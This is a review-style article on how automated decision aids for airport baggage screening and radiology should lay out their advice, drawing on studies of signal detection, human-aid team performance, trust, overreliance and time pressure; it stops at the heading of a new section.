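# Interface layout for automated decision aids in repetitive and diagnostic tasks

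## Automated aids, two kinds of decision and how performance is measured

An automated aid is a system that gives a person advice or information on a case while the person makes the final decision. Hospitals use aids that flag possible disease on scans, and airports use aids that flag possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes this kind of airport system. An aid's interface may show a single word, a coloured box, a score or a list of reasons. Layout means what the interface shows, where, in what form and in what order, and what the user must do to see more.

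Common design advice is to give a sparse display to people who make quick, frequent decisions, and a display that helps with gathering evidence to people who are working out a diagnosis. Testing this advice requires a clear account of the two kinds of work and a way to measure how well a person and an aid perform together.

### A screener and a radiologist

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes airport screeners who search an image of a bag for prohibited items and decide "within seconds" whether the bag is harmless or needs a second search. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of 41 screeners at an international airport, who had at most 20 seconds per bag. Those on the normal schedule saw roughly 120 images in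 a session of about 21 minutes, or one about every ten seconds. European rules require a break or a change of task after each session, and most screeners work several sessions in a shift.

A radiologist reading an MRI scan of a painful shoulder has to find what looks abnormal, think of possible causes, check them against the rest of the images and write a report. Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, asked 144 radiologists how long they take to read such scans, and their median estimates ranged from 8 minutes for a knee to 11 for a wrist. In a British lung screening trial, radiologists submitted a time for each case, and the results were similar. Four radiologists reading CT scans on their own averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per case, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*.

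In a repetitive decision, such as the screener's, a person chooses among a few fixed responses within seconds and repeats this over many similar cases. In a diagnostic decision, such as the radiologist's, a person gathers and weighs evidence to judge what explains a case. The obvious differences are the time per case and the number of possible answers, but prevalence, feedback and the consequences of errors also matter.

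Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes laboratory work in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when prevalence dropped from 50% to 1%. Passengers' bags almost never contain real bombs or guns. By contrast, doctors order shoulder scans for patients who already have symptoms, so an abnormal finding is not surprising.

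Feedback is scarce in both jobs, but airports create some with software that projects pre-recorded images of weapons onto images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they caught the fake. In the group that Buser and colleagues let screen for up to an hour, screeners saw an average of 287 projected threats among 13,073 images, about 2%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of projected threats. Radiologists may learn the right answer weeks later from a biopsy or an operation, or they may never learn it.

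A missed weapon can endanger an aircraft. A false alarm sends a harmless bag to a manual search and slows the queue, a problem that Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*. The radiologist can miss a disease or report one that is absent, but can also see an abnormality and explain it wrongly, an error with no equivalent in the screener's two-button decision. Errors of judgement after a successful search are common. In an early eye-tracking study of radiologists looking for lung nodules, which Brunyé and colleagues recount, about 30% of the errors involved nodules that the radiologist never looked at, and another 25% involved a glance shorter than 600 milliseconds. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer than that and still decided wrongly. A box around the nodule would help when the radiologist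 would otherwise never look at it, but probably much less when the radiologist looks at it and misjudges it.

The two kinds of decision are the ends of a range, and a job title is not enough to place a task on it. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports that radiologists reading chest X-rays from routine health checks took a median of 14 seconds per image without an aid and 19 seconds with one, which is close to a screener's pace. Breast screening also falls between the ends, because it is a diagnostic task that radiologists repeat thousands of times at a prevalence of 1% or less.

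### What the designer controls

A designer who already has an aid, with a given accuracy, still has five kinds of choice to make about its output.

- Content: what the aid tells the user. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared an aid that supports the gathering of information with one that supports the decision itself. A status display likewise tells the user what the situation is, and a recommendation display tells the user what to do about it. Reasons and confidence figures are further content.
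- Form: words, colours, numbers, outlines or shading. A binary alarm has two states, such as "danger" and "safe". A likelihood alarm has several, which show how confident the aid is.
- Position: on the image, beside it or on another screen. An aid can put a box around a suspicious object or leave the user to find it.
- Order: whether the advice comes before the user looks at the case, at the same time, or after the user has given an answer of his or her own.
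- Effort: what the user must do to see more. The advice or the evidence behind it may be in plain view, one click away or available only after a delay.

Designers of real interfaces settle all five at once. In a simulated subway checkpoint that Zhou (2026) built for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a message and a colour bar appeared at the bottom of the screen and a red rectangle marked the suspect item. One version also dimmed and hid every image that the aid had classed as safe. This choice about effort has large consequences for anything the aid misses. The hospital software in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* attached its findings to the chest X-ray as extra images and added a column of abnormality scores to the radiologist's worklist, so the radiologist could see a score before opening the case.

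### Hits, false alarms and the sensitivity index

Most experiments on repetitive decisions score people with signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Each case either contains the target or does not, and each answer is yes or no, so there are four outcomes. Saying yes to a target is a hit and saying no to one is a miss. Saying yes when there is no target is a false alarm, and saying no is a correct rejection. The same bookkeeping works for an aid on its own. Zhou set one version of the subway aid to be right on 90 images out of 100, with a forbidden item in 30 of them:

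| | Aid's message: "Danger" | Aid's message: "Safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden item present (30 images) | 27 hits | 3 misses |
| No forbidden item (70 images) | 7 false alarms | 63 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 27/30, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 7/70, or 10%. Neither number means much alone, because a screener could reach a hit rate of 100% by calling every bag dangerous. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a screener who called every bag safe would be right for 70% of these images, and almost always right in real screening, where weapons are rare.

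The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28 and 10% gives −1.28. The aid's d′ is therefore 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. A d′ of 0 means the answers are unrelated to the targets.

The theory behind the formula assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Images with targets give more evidence on average, but the bell curves for images with and without targets overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Moving the cutoff raises or lowers hits and false alarms together but doesn't change d′, which is the distance between the curves. A more cautious observer with the same d′ of 2.56 might raise false alarms on only 2% of harmless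 bags and would catch about 69% of the weapons.

Baggage images do not quite obey this picture. Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional screeners to be readier to reject bags, and their d′ fell, although nothing had happened to their ability to see weapons. The likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, so the evidence is more spread out for bags with targets than for bags without. The researchers advise reporting an adjusted index next to d′:

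dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

They set s, the ratio of the two spreads, at 0.5. The correction matters for layout research because a display that only makes people more willing to say yes could look harmful if d′ were the only measure.

The index doesn't suit diagnostic decisions well because it covers only questions with two answers. A radiologist who spots a shadow on the lung but names the wrong disease would score a hit.

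### How good a team could be

If a person and an aid each have some ability to tell targets from non-targets, the best they could do together has a simple formula, provided that their errors are independent:

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

If a human has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and an aid has a sensitivity of 2.0, the ideal team reaches √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. With targets in half the cases and a neutral cutoff, the team would answer about 89% of cases correctly, compared with 77% for the human alone and 84% for the aid alone.

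The formula comes from adding the human's evidence to the aid's. Suppose the team weights them by 1.5 and 2.0 on every case, to match their abilities. A target then raises the weighted sum by 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 on average. The random spread of the sum is √6.25 = 2.5, and dividing the average rise by this spread gives 2.5. The weights don't have to be exact, since equal weights would still give 2.47.

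*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) treats this figure as an upper bound. Real teams fall below it for two reasons. First, reaching the sum requires graded evidence from the aid, but many aids give only a yes or no. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows that the best response to such an aid is to lower one's cutoff after an alert and raise it when there is no alert. Second, the same images are often hard for both the person and the aid, so their errors are not independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an informative aid than without it.

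People fall well short of the ideal use of an aid even when conditions favour them. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments in which 113 adults judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The aid was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3), its errors were designed to be independent of theirs, and the participants knew its accuracy and got feedback after every answer. In the first experiment, the aid raised hits from 82% to 90% and lowered false alarms from 14% to 10%, and over all three experiments it raised d′ by 0.54. But the teams' d′ was still 1.00 below the ideal, and 0.29 below what it would have been if the better of the two, person or aid, had decided every case. The participants moved their cutoffs in the direction of the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should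 have.

A team that settles disagreements by a crude rule can do worse than its better member. If a coin toss settles every disagreement between a human with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0, the team's hit and false-alarm rates are the averages of the two, and its d′ is 1.74, better than the human's but worse than the aid's. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), where people looked for knives in X-ray images with a 93%-reliable aid, this rule came closest to predicting their scores. Zhou's participants averaged 1.87 in one condition where the aid alone scored 2.56, although that group had only six people.

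The gap between actual and ideal performance seems to widen when an aid could help most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied task difficulty and aid reliability among 127 participants, and performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

These are mostly laboratory tasks with novices, but the general pattern holds more widely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main figures from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with an AI aid performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An aid can therefore improve a person's work even when the two together do worse than the aid alone, so it matters which comparison a study makes.

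### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is the user's attitude that the aid will help, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice. A radiologist may rate an aid highly but rarely change a reading because of it, while a screener facing a long queue may accept advice from an aid they doubt.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and reliance in 298 people who used a simulated aid to predict which university students would drop out. Trust scores correlated only weakly with agreement with the aid (r = .25), so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance because users may have reached the same answer on their own. Some participants therefore had to answer before they saw the advice. When the aid's answer differed from theirs,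 they switched to it 35% of the time.

Overreliance is following an aid's advice when it is wrong. For example, a screener may let through a bag containing a knife because the aid called it safe. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when an aid marks a real fracture and the radiologist dismisses it as a shadow. Older research calls these errors misuse and disuse, terms that *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) still uses.

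Researchers disagree about whether overreliance or underreliance on automated aids is the bigger problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) attributes the disappointing results of human-AI teams partly to complacency and automation bias, both forms of overreliance. The dot and baggage experiments suggest the reverse, since their participants would have scored higher by deferring to the aid more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance more common. In its own question-answering study, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI and were misled on 1.7%. Which problem is bigger probably depends on how good the aid is compared with the user. Studies have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately, because a team's overall accuracy rises both when people accept more advice from a good aid and when they get better at telling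 its good advice from its bad.

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It is a habit of working, whereas overreliance is a countable outcome. A radiologist who looks only where the aid has put a mark shows automation bias on every scan, including the many where the aid is right and no error follows. The habit causes harm when a tumour lies outside the marks. Counting wrong answers therefore understates the habit as long as the aid performs well, and researchers who want to detect it have to observe how people search, for instance by tracking their eyes.

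## Why the layout might depend on the task, and tests that vary the time available

The advice to use sparse displays for quick decisions and fuller ones for diagnosis assumes that people think differently in the two kinds of work, and that a display should suit how they think. Four accounts from psychology and design research support some version of this assumption, but they differ on what distinguishes one task from another, so they don't all lead to the same layout.

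### Hammond's cognitive continuum

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond treated intuition and analysis as two ends of a continuum, with most everyday judgement in between. Near the intuitive end, a person takes in many cues quickly, averages them without quite knowing how, and makes many small errors. A person near the analytical end applies an explicit rule slowly and consistently, and is usually close to the right answer but occasionally far off.

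Hammond arranged tasks along a similar continuum. A task encourages intuition if it presents many overlapping cues at once, people have to judge them by eye, and nobody knows a rule for combining them. A task with a few measured cues and a known rule encourages analysis. The display also matters, because the same facts can appear as a picture or as figures.

It follows that a display should draw people's thinking towards its own end of the continuum, and that people should be most accurate when the display suits the task. An X-ray image of a bag lies near the intuitive end because it contains dozens of overlapping shapes and there is no formula for combining them. On this account, a screener would do better with marks on a picture than with a table of probabilities.

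Hammond and colleagues tested both predictions on 21 expert highway engineers, each of whom gave about 20 hours to the project. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) is the detailed report, and *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987) is the journal paper. The engineers judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado on three questions:

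- Beauty, for which engineers have no method. The researchers compared the answers with ratings by 91 citizens.
- Safety, for which engineers agree on the important features but have no formula. The researchers compared the answers with seven years of accident records.
- Capacity, which engineers can calculate from a standard manual.

For each question, the engineers judged the roads first from film strips and later from bar graphs of eight to ten measured features. Finally, they wrote a formula that would score any such road. The researchers expected film strips to work best for beauty, bar graphs for safety, and formulas for capacity.

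The first prediction held. The researchers scored each engineer's thinking partly from how consistent their judgements were and the pattern of their errors. For 19 of the 21 engineers, the scores moved in the expected direction across the nine combinations of question and display. The average correlation was 0.51. The display shifted the engineers' thinking at least as much as the question did.

The second prediction mostly failed. For capacity, the expected order (formula, then bar graph, then film) was more common than chance, although 11 of 20 engineers did better with film or graphs than with their own formula. For safety, there was no clear order. For beauty, the result was the reverse of the prediction, since 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula.

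Hammond and colleagues explained the reversal afterwards. The citizens' ratings were very close to a simple sum of visible features. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty and knew no better method than adding up the factors, which happened to be the right rule. A formula also applies its rule in the same way to every road, while a person judging by eye is less consistent. Formulas did occasionally produce large errors. One engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and its answers correlated at −0.57 with the true values. With that error and a smaller one corrected, the correlation was 0.88, and he went from the worst engineer on that question to the best.

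The experiment is limited as evidence about automated aids because no aid gave any advice. Every engineer also saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have improved their performance with the formulas. The engineers spent an average of 64 seconds on each film strip and 19 seconds on each bar graph, so a designer can't assume that an intuitive, pictorial display will save a screener time.

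### Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour

In a 1983 paper, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, set out a different division, into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is fluent and needs little attention, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and carries out the response that goes with it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no familiar rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works.

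The same piece of information can serve all three. An operator can use the reading on a flow meter to hold a valve steady, or treat a certain value as the cue to start a standard procedure. If the reading makes no sense, the operator can use it to work out what has broken. In a decision aid, a red box that means "search this bag" is a cue for a rule. A radiologist who cannot explain a shadow on a lung gets little help from such a cue and needs to see how the findings relate to each other.

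Rasmussen's account therefore supports using a simple, unmistakable cue for routine cases and a view of the underlying relationships for unfamiliar ones. But the levels describe what a person is doing at a given moment, not their occupation. A screener who finds a strange device in a bag has to reason about it, and a radiologist looking at another normal chest X-ray may be working almost entirely by rule. A fixed layout for each job would therefore sometimes be wrong in either one.

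### The proximity compatibility principle

Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell, American human factors researchers, set out the standard version of their principle in 1995. Under this principle, items should be close on a display if they are close in the user's mind, meaning that the user has to combine them to reach a judgement. Items are close on a display if they are near each other, share a colour or form parts of one shape. Information that the user must judge separately should be kept apart, because neighbouring items distract.

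A screener deciding whether a flagged object is really a knife must combine the aid's advice with the image, so the mark should be on the object. A radiologist checking whether a nodule has grown must compare two scans, so the scans should be side by side. However, a radiologist who wants to form an opinion before considering the aid's advice has to focus on the image alone, and a coloured outline would distract from it.

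This principle does not depend on the pace of the work. A quick decision and a slow diagnosis may both require information to be shown close together at one step and apart at another. If Wickens and Carswell are right, designers should ask which pieces of information the user has to combine, rather than whether the display should be sparse or full.

### The Expertise, Risk and Time framework

The fourth account is the closest to the common advice. Auste Simkute and colleagues proposed the Expertise, Risk and Time framework in *Explainability for experts* (2021), and Simkute developed it further in a doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024). The framework bases the design of the explanations that come with an aid's output on the user's expertise, the stakes and the time available.

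The framework draws on research into how experts decide outside the laboratory. Under time pressure, experts tend to recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on the first response that seems workable. With more time, they can build an explanation, look for facts that don't fit it, and revise it. On this reasoning, when time pressure is high, the interface should help the expert recognise the situation at a glance by showing the few cues that matter and little text. When time pressure is low, it should help the expert explore the evidence and compare possible explanations.

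Simkute based the framework on published research and on workshops where interface designers suggested features, and illustrated it with imagined uses in journalism, such as a tool that suggests pictures for a story. The work included no performance tests. Workshops can show what designers find sensible, but not whether an expert with 20 seconds to spare makes better decisions with the sparse display than with the full one.

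### What people do when the time is cut

Time is the easiest of these differences to test, because researchers can shorten the deadline while keeping the task and the aid the same. They need only one layout to test whether people use an aid differently when they are in a hurry. To test whether the best layout changes with the deadline, they need at least two layouts and two deadlines.

Several experiments found that people in a hurry rely on an aid more. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulation of an unmanned aircraft, with an aid of high or low reliability. Those under time pressure were more likely to follow the aid. As a result, the person and aid together performed better when the aid was highly reliable and worse when it was unreliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited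 Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes another experiment by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better.

The idea that a deadline could improve decisions fits the evidence that people make too little use of good aids. It also fits the formula for the ideal team, which weights each member in proportion to its sensitivity. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1.5 with plenty of time and 1.0 in a hurry, while the aid has 2.0 either way. The aid should then get about 1.3 times the person's weight when there is plenty of time and twice the person's weight in a hurry. Relying more on the aid under time pressure can therefore be right, but it is a mistake when the aid is less accurate than the person believes.

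Experiments with luggage images have not reproduced the benefit. Rieger and Manzey (*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, 2020) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. Less time never improved overall performance, and participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 2021) found something similar with 45 novices, who had 5 or 10 seconds per image. Before each image, a red or green circle appeared for half a second to show the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants detected more with the longer deadline, and on average the aid made them worse. The researchers attribute this to the aid not being reliable enough to improve on what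 people could do unaided.

That experiment also recorded how thoroughly people searched. After a brief view of the whole image, participants could see only the small part they uncovered with the mouse. Under the shorter deadline, they gave up sooner, uncovering less of the bags that contained no weapon. Giving up sooner saves time on harmless bags but increases the chance of missing a weapon.

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the same technique and had participants search a simulated medical image for certain letters. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when they had the aid and when they were in a hurry, so the aid seems to have protected their scores because they followed its advice without checking it much, which is automation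 bias. Even so, people working with the aid always had lower sensitivity than the aid alone.

Together, these studies suggest that hurried people search less, and that with a good aid this may do little or no harm to their performance. Whether hurrying helps them depends on how much better the aid is than they are and how much they already followed it. Using an aid more doesn't always mean thinking differently. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people planning military strikes under time pressure used the aid more often but showed no significant change in how they solved the problems. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which a shorter deadline moves people from analysis to recognition.

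### Whether a shorter deadline changes the best layout

Rieger and Manzey tested two arrangements of their luggage task. In one, the advice came before the participant inspected the image, and the 4.5-second limit reduced performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and the limit reduced performance only for people working without an aid. The researchers concluded that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. The evidence for this is indirect because the two arrangements were tested in separate experiments.

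*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared the arrangements within one experiment and reached a different conclusion. Participants played doctors treating a series of sick aliens. For each alien, they had to use a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules to work out which medicine fitted best. An AI aid recommended a medicine and named a symptom as its reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Participants earned a full point for the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one.

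The main experiment had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. Some got no AI advice, some saw it with the puzzle, some saw it after giving a first answer, and some got a random mixture of the three. Half the participants had two countdown clocks on the screen, one for the session and one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue. Overreliance here is the share of imperfect recommendations that participants followed.

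| Condition | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

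Without the clocks, the timing of the advice made little difference. With them, participants who saw the advice from the start were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who had to answer first, and about as accurate, but they followed bad advice much more often. At these speeds, a person would finish roughly 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 22 with delayed advice, so immediate advice leads to more correct answers per shift but also more uncorrected errors from the aid. Whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does, which is much greater at an airport than in an alien clinic.

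The difference in deadlines may help explain why the two results differ. Participants in the luggage task had a fixed time for every image, so early advice could not let them move on sooner. Participants in the alien task could use any time they saved on the next patient.

Two further experiments, summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), suggest why the order matters more when time is short. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and found that with less time they were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. When Cao and colleagues showed a recommendation only after people had made a first decision, time pressure made people less likely to give up their own answer. In both cases people under pressure stuck to whatever came first, which psychologists call anchoring. The order a designer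 chooses therefore affects which errors people are likely to keep under a tight deadline.

The common advice concerns how much information is on the screen, which is separate from the order of the aid's advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft varied the amount of information by making the display more or less transparent, meaning that it showed more or less of the basis for the aid's advice. Participants managed a fleet of simulated uninhabited vehicles and had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the aid's choice of vehicle for a mission.

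The shorter deadline made participants less accurate and increased the workload they reported. The more transparent display made them more accurate, and they found it easier to use and trusted it more, but it didn't make up for the loss of time. If the common advice were right, the fuller display should have hurt performance at 12 seconds, but Tatasciore and Loft report no such reversal. This counts against the advice in its simple form and against the high-pressure half of the Expertise, Risk and Time framework. However, a screener spends about 12 seconds on an entire bag, including the search, and these participants had no picture to search, so a fuller display might still do harm at four seconds.

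None of these experiments directly tests Rasmussen's levels or the proximity compatibility principle. A test of Rasmussen's account would need to establish whether each participant was applying a rule or reasoning without one, and then whether different layouts suited the two ways of working. A test of the principle would need to vary the distance between the advice and the evidence in two tasks, one that requires people to combine them and another that requires people to focus on one of them. Researchers could then add time pressure to see whether it changes the result, but neither account gives a strong reason to expect that it would.

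### Difficult cases and high stakes

Cases that take the same time may differ in difficulty, and difficulty changes how useful it is to rely on an aid. Tunstall and Rice varied both time pressure and how hard the target was to find. Hurrying people into following a reliable aid helped less when the target was easy to find. People who can see the target themselves gain less from deferring to an aid, and a shorter deadline mainly takes away time they would have used to get the answer right.

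Swaroop and colleagues built easy and hard puzzles that looked alike. In one analysis, they took only the participants who had the clocks and a mixture of arrangements, and compared those who tended to follow bad advice with those who didn't. On easy puzzles, the more trusting half were equally accurate with immediate and delayed advice, but quicker with immediate advice. On hard puzzles, a delay raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. The more sceptical half gained no accuracy from a delay on hard puzzles and lost time. The tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable, as people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten. If this held in real work, an interface could delay its advice only for the users and cases that need it, instead of using one layout for a whole job. However, the analysis was exploratory, and no participant in it used an interface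 that adapted in this way.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that the pace of work can also become a habit. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who started without clocks worked faster in later blocks without them than in their first, and behaved much as they did under time pressure. The experiment found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure, probably because participants had come to behave similarly in both conditions. A screener who has just worked through a long queue may keep up the same pace after the queue clears.

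Higher stakes seem to have the opposite effect from time pressure. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants again assigned unmanned vehicles to missions, with more money at stake on some decisions than on others. They could check the aid's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. When more was at stake, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but they reported a higher workload. Unlike in Tatasciore and Loft's study, a more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate. It also reduced checking, so some users seem to treat an explanation as a substitute for verification. These results matter for both screeners and radiologists, who face high stakes, and they give the risk part of Simkute's framework better support than the time part has.

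### A diagnosis made in two minutes

Doctors usually have time to weigh the evidence for a diagnosis, but in emergency medicine they may have only a minute or two. The common advice is unclear for such a case, because the time limit calls for a sparse display with a plain recommendation, while the diagnostic decision calls for a display of the evidence.

Mastrianni and colleagues built two versions of a decision aid for treating badly injured children. The doctors they interviewed asked for a clean display that highlighted abnormal findings and showed changes in vital signs. One version was a status display, which collected the relevant findings and marked the abnormal ones. The other added the estimated risk and a recommendation on whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

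The researchers then recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems for an online experiment. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients, all of them borderline for at least one of the two treatments. A voice described the injury and the examination for about 90 seconds, and participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it stopped. They worked on three cases with no aid, three with the status display and six with the recommendation added. The findings appeared on the display as the voice reported them, but the recommendation, which was right 75% of the time, appeared only at the end. The time limit was the same in every condition, so the study compares layouts under time pressure but doesn't measure the effect of that pressure.

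The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendation display as with no aid (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the status display they were 1.26 times as high as with no aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The odds were 1.44 times as high with the recommendation display as with the status display, but this result was also inconclusive (0.96 to 2.14). Participants took about the same time in all three conditions.

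A non-medical experiment had a similar result. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied recommendations and supporting information separately in the uninhabited vehicle task. They expected the extra information to help most when there was no recommendation, because participants would then have to work out the answer themselves. Participants did seem to study the information more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation. Both experiments suggest that evidence alone is not the right support for people who must weigh it quickly.

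The details of the medical study make it less certain than the headline result suggests that the recommendations improved accuracy. Doctors who saw a correct recommendation changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 decisions. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong had no detectable effect on accuracy, which is surprising if recommendations produced the improvement. Accuracy also differed between the two conditions before any recommendation appeared. Of the final answers that doctors chose while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition and 55% with the status display, although both displays had looked the same until then. Part of that gap is an artefact, because wrong early answers that doctors later corrected are not counted as early answers. But 15 corrections are probably too few to account for the whole gap, and chance or differences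 between the cases may explain the rest.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, often as a check on a decision they had already made, and twelve said they had ignored them. Some of the doctors worried about the legal consequences of overruling the system. They had fewer objections to the status display, which they saw as more objective, although one surgeon pointed out that it could still emphasise the wrong finding.

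Timing limited how much the recommendations could affect participants' decisions. In about half of the decisions, participants chose a first answer before hearing the results of the physical examination. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Participants would have seen more of the recommendations if they had appeared earlier, but in a real emergency the aid would then have fewer findings to work from and would be wrong more often.

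## How trust builds over repeated decisions and what the first error does

People who use the same aid for months judge it partly by what they remember of earlier cases. If it has been right so far, they have a reason to check it less, because checking takes time and has found no errors. But checking less gives them fewer chances to notice errors, so the aid looks more reliable than it is. When they eventually see it make an error, they trust it less and check it more carefully. If the aid then works well, their trust at least partly recovers.

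Experiments provide fairly good evidence that trust falls after the first error and then recovers. There is weaker evidence that people become steadily more careless as a run of correct advice gets longer.

### How long an aid can go without an error

If an aid is right with probability p on each case, and its errors are independent, it gets n cases in a row right with probability pⁿ. An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right.

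| Aid's accuracy | Chance of no error in 20 cases | Chance of no error in 100 cases | Cases until an error is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |

If an aid is 99% accurate, a screener who sees 120 images per session would encounter no aid errors in about 30% of sessions. With a 95% accurate aid, an error-free session would almost never happen.

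A run of correct answers is only weak evidence that an aid is excellent. Suppose a user initially thinks an aid is equally likely to be 95% or 99% accurate. After 20 correct answers, the user should put the chance that it is 99% accurate at about 70%. An error is five times as likely from a 95% accurate aid, so a single error should lower that chance to about 31%. The aid would then need 39 more correct answers to cancel out the error. A sharp fall in trust followed by a slow recovery can therefore be a reasonable response to the evidence.

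Users learn only from the errors they notice. Someone who checks one in five cases from an aid that is 95% reliable will notice, on average, at most one error per hundred cases, so the aid will look about 99% reliable.

In baggage screening, false alarms are also easier to notice than misses. Zhou's subway aid caught 90% of forbidden items and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless images. If 2% of images contained a threat, a session of 120 images would include about 12 false alarms and have a 79% chance of no misses. A manual search exposes each false alarm, but nobody searches a bag that both the aid and the screener have passed, so the screener rarely learns of a miss.

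### The first failure in a simulated control room

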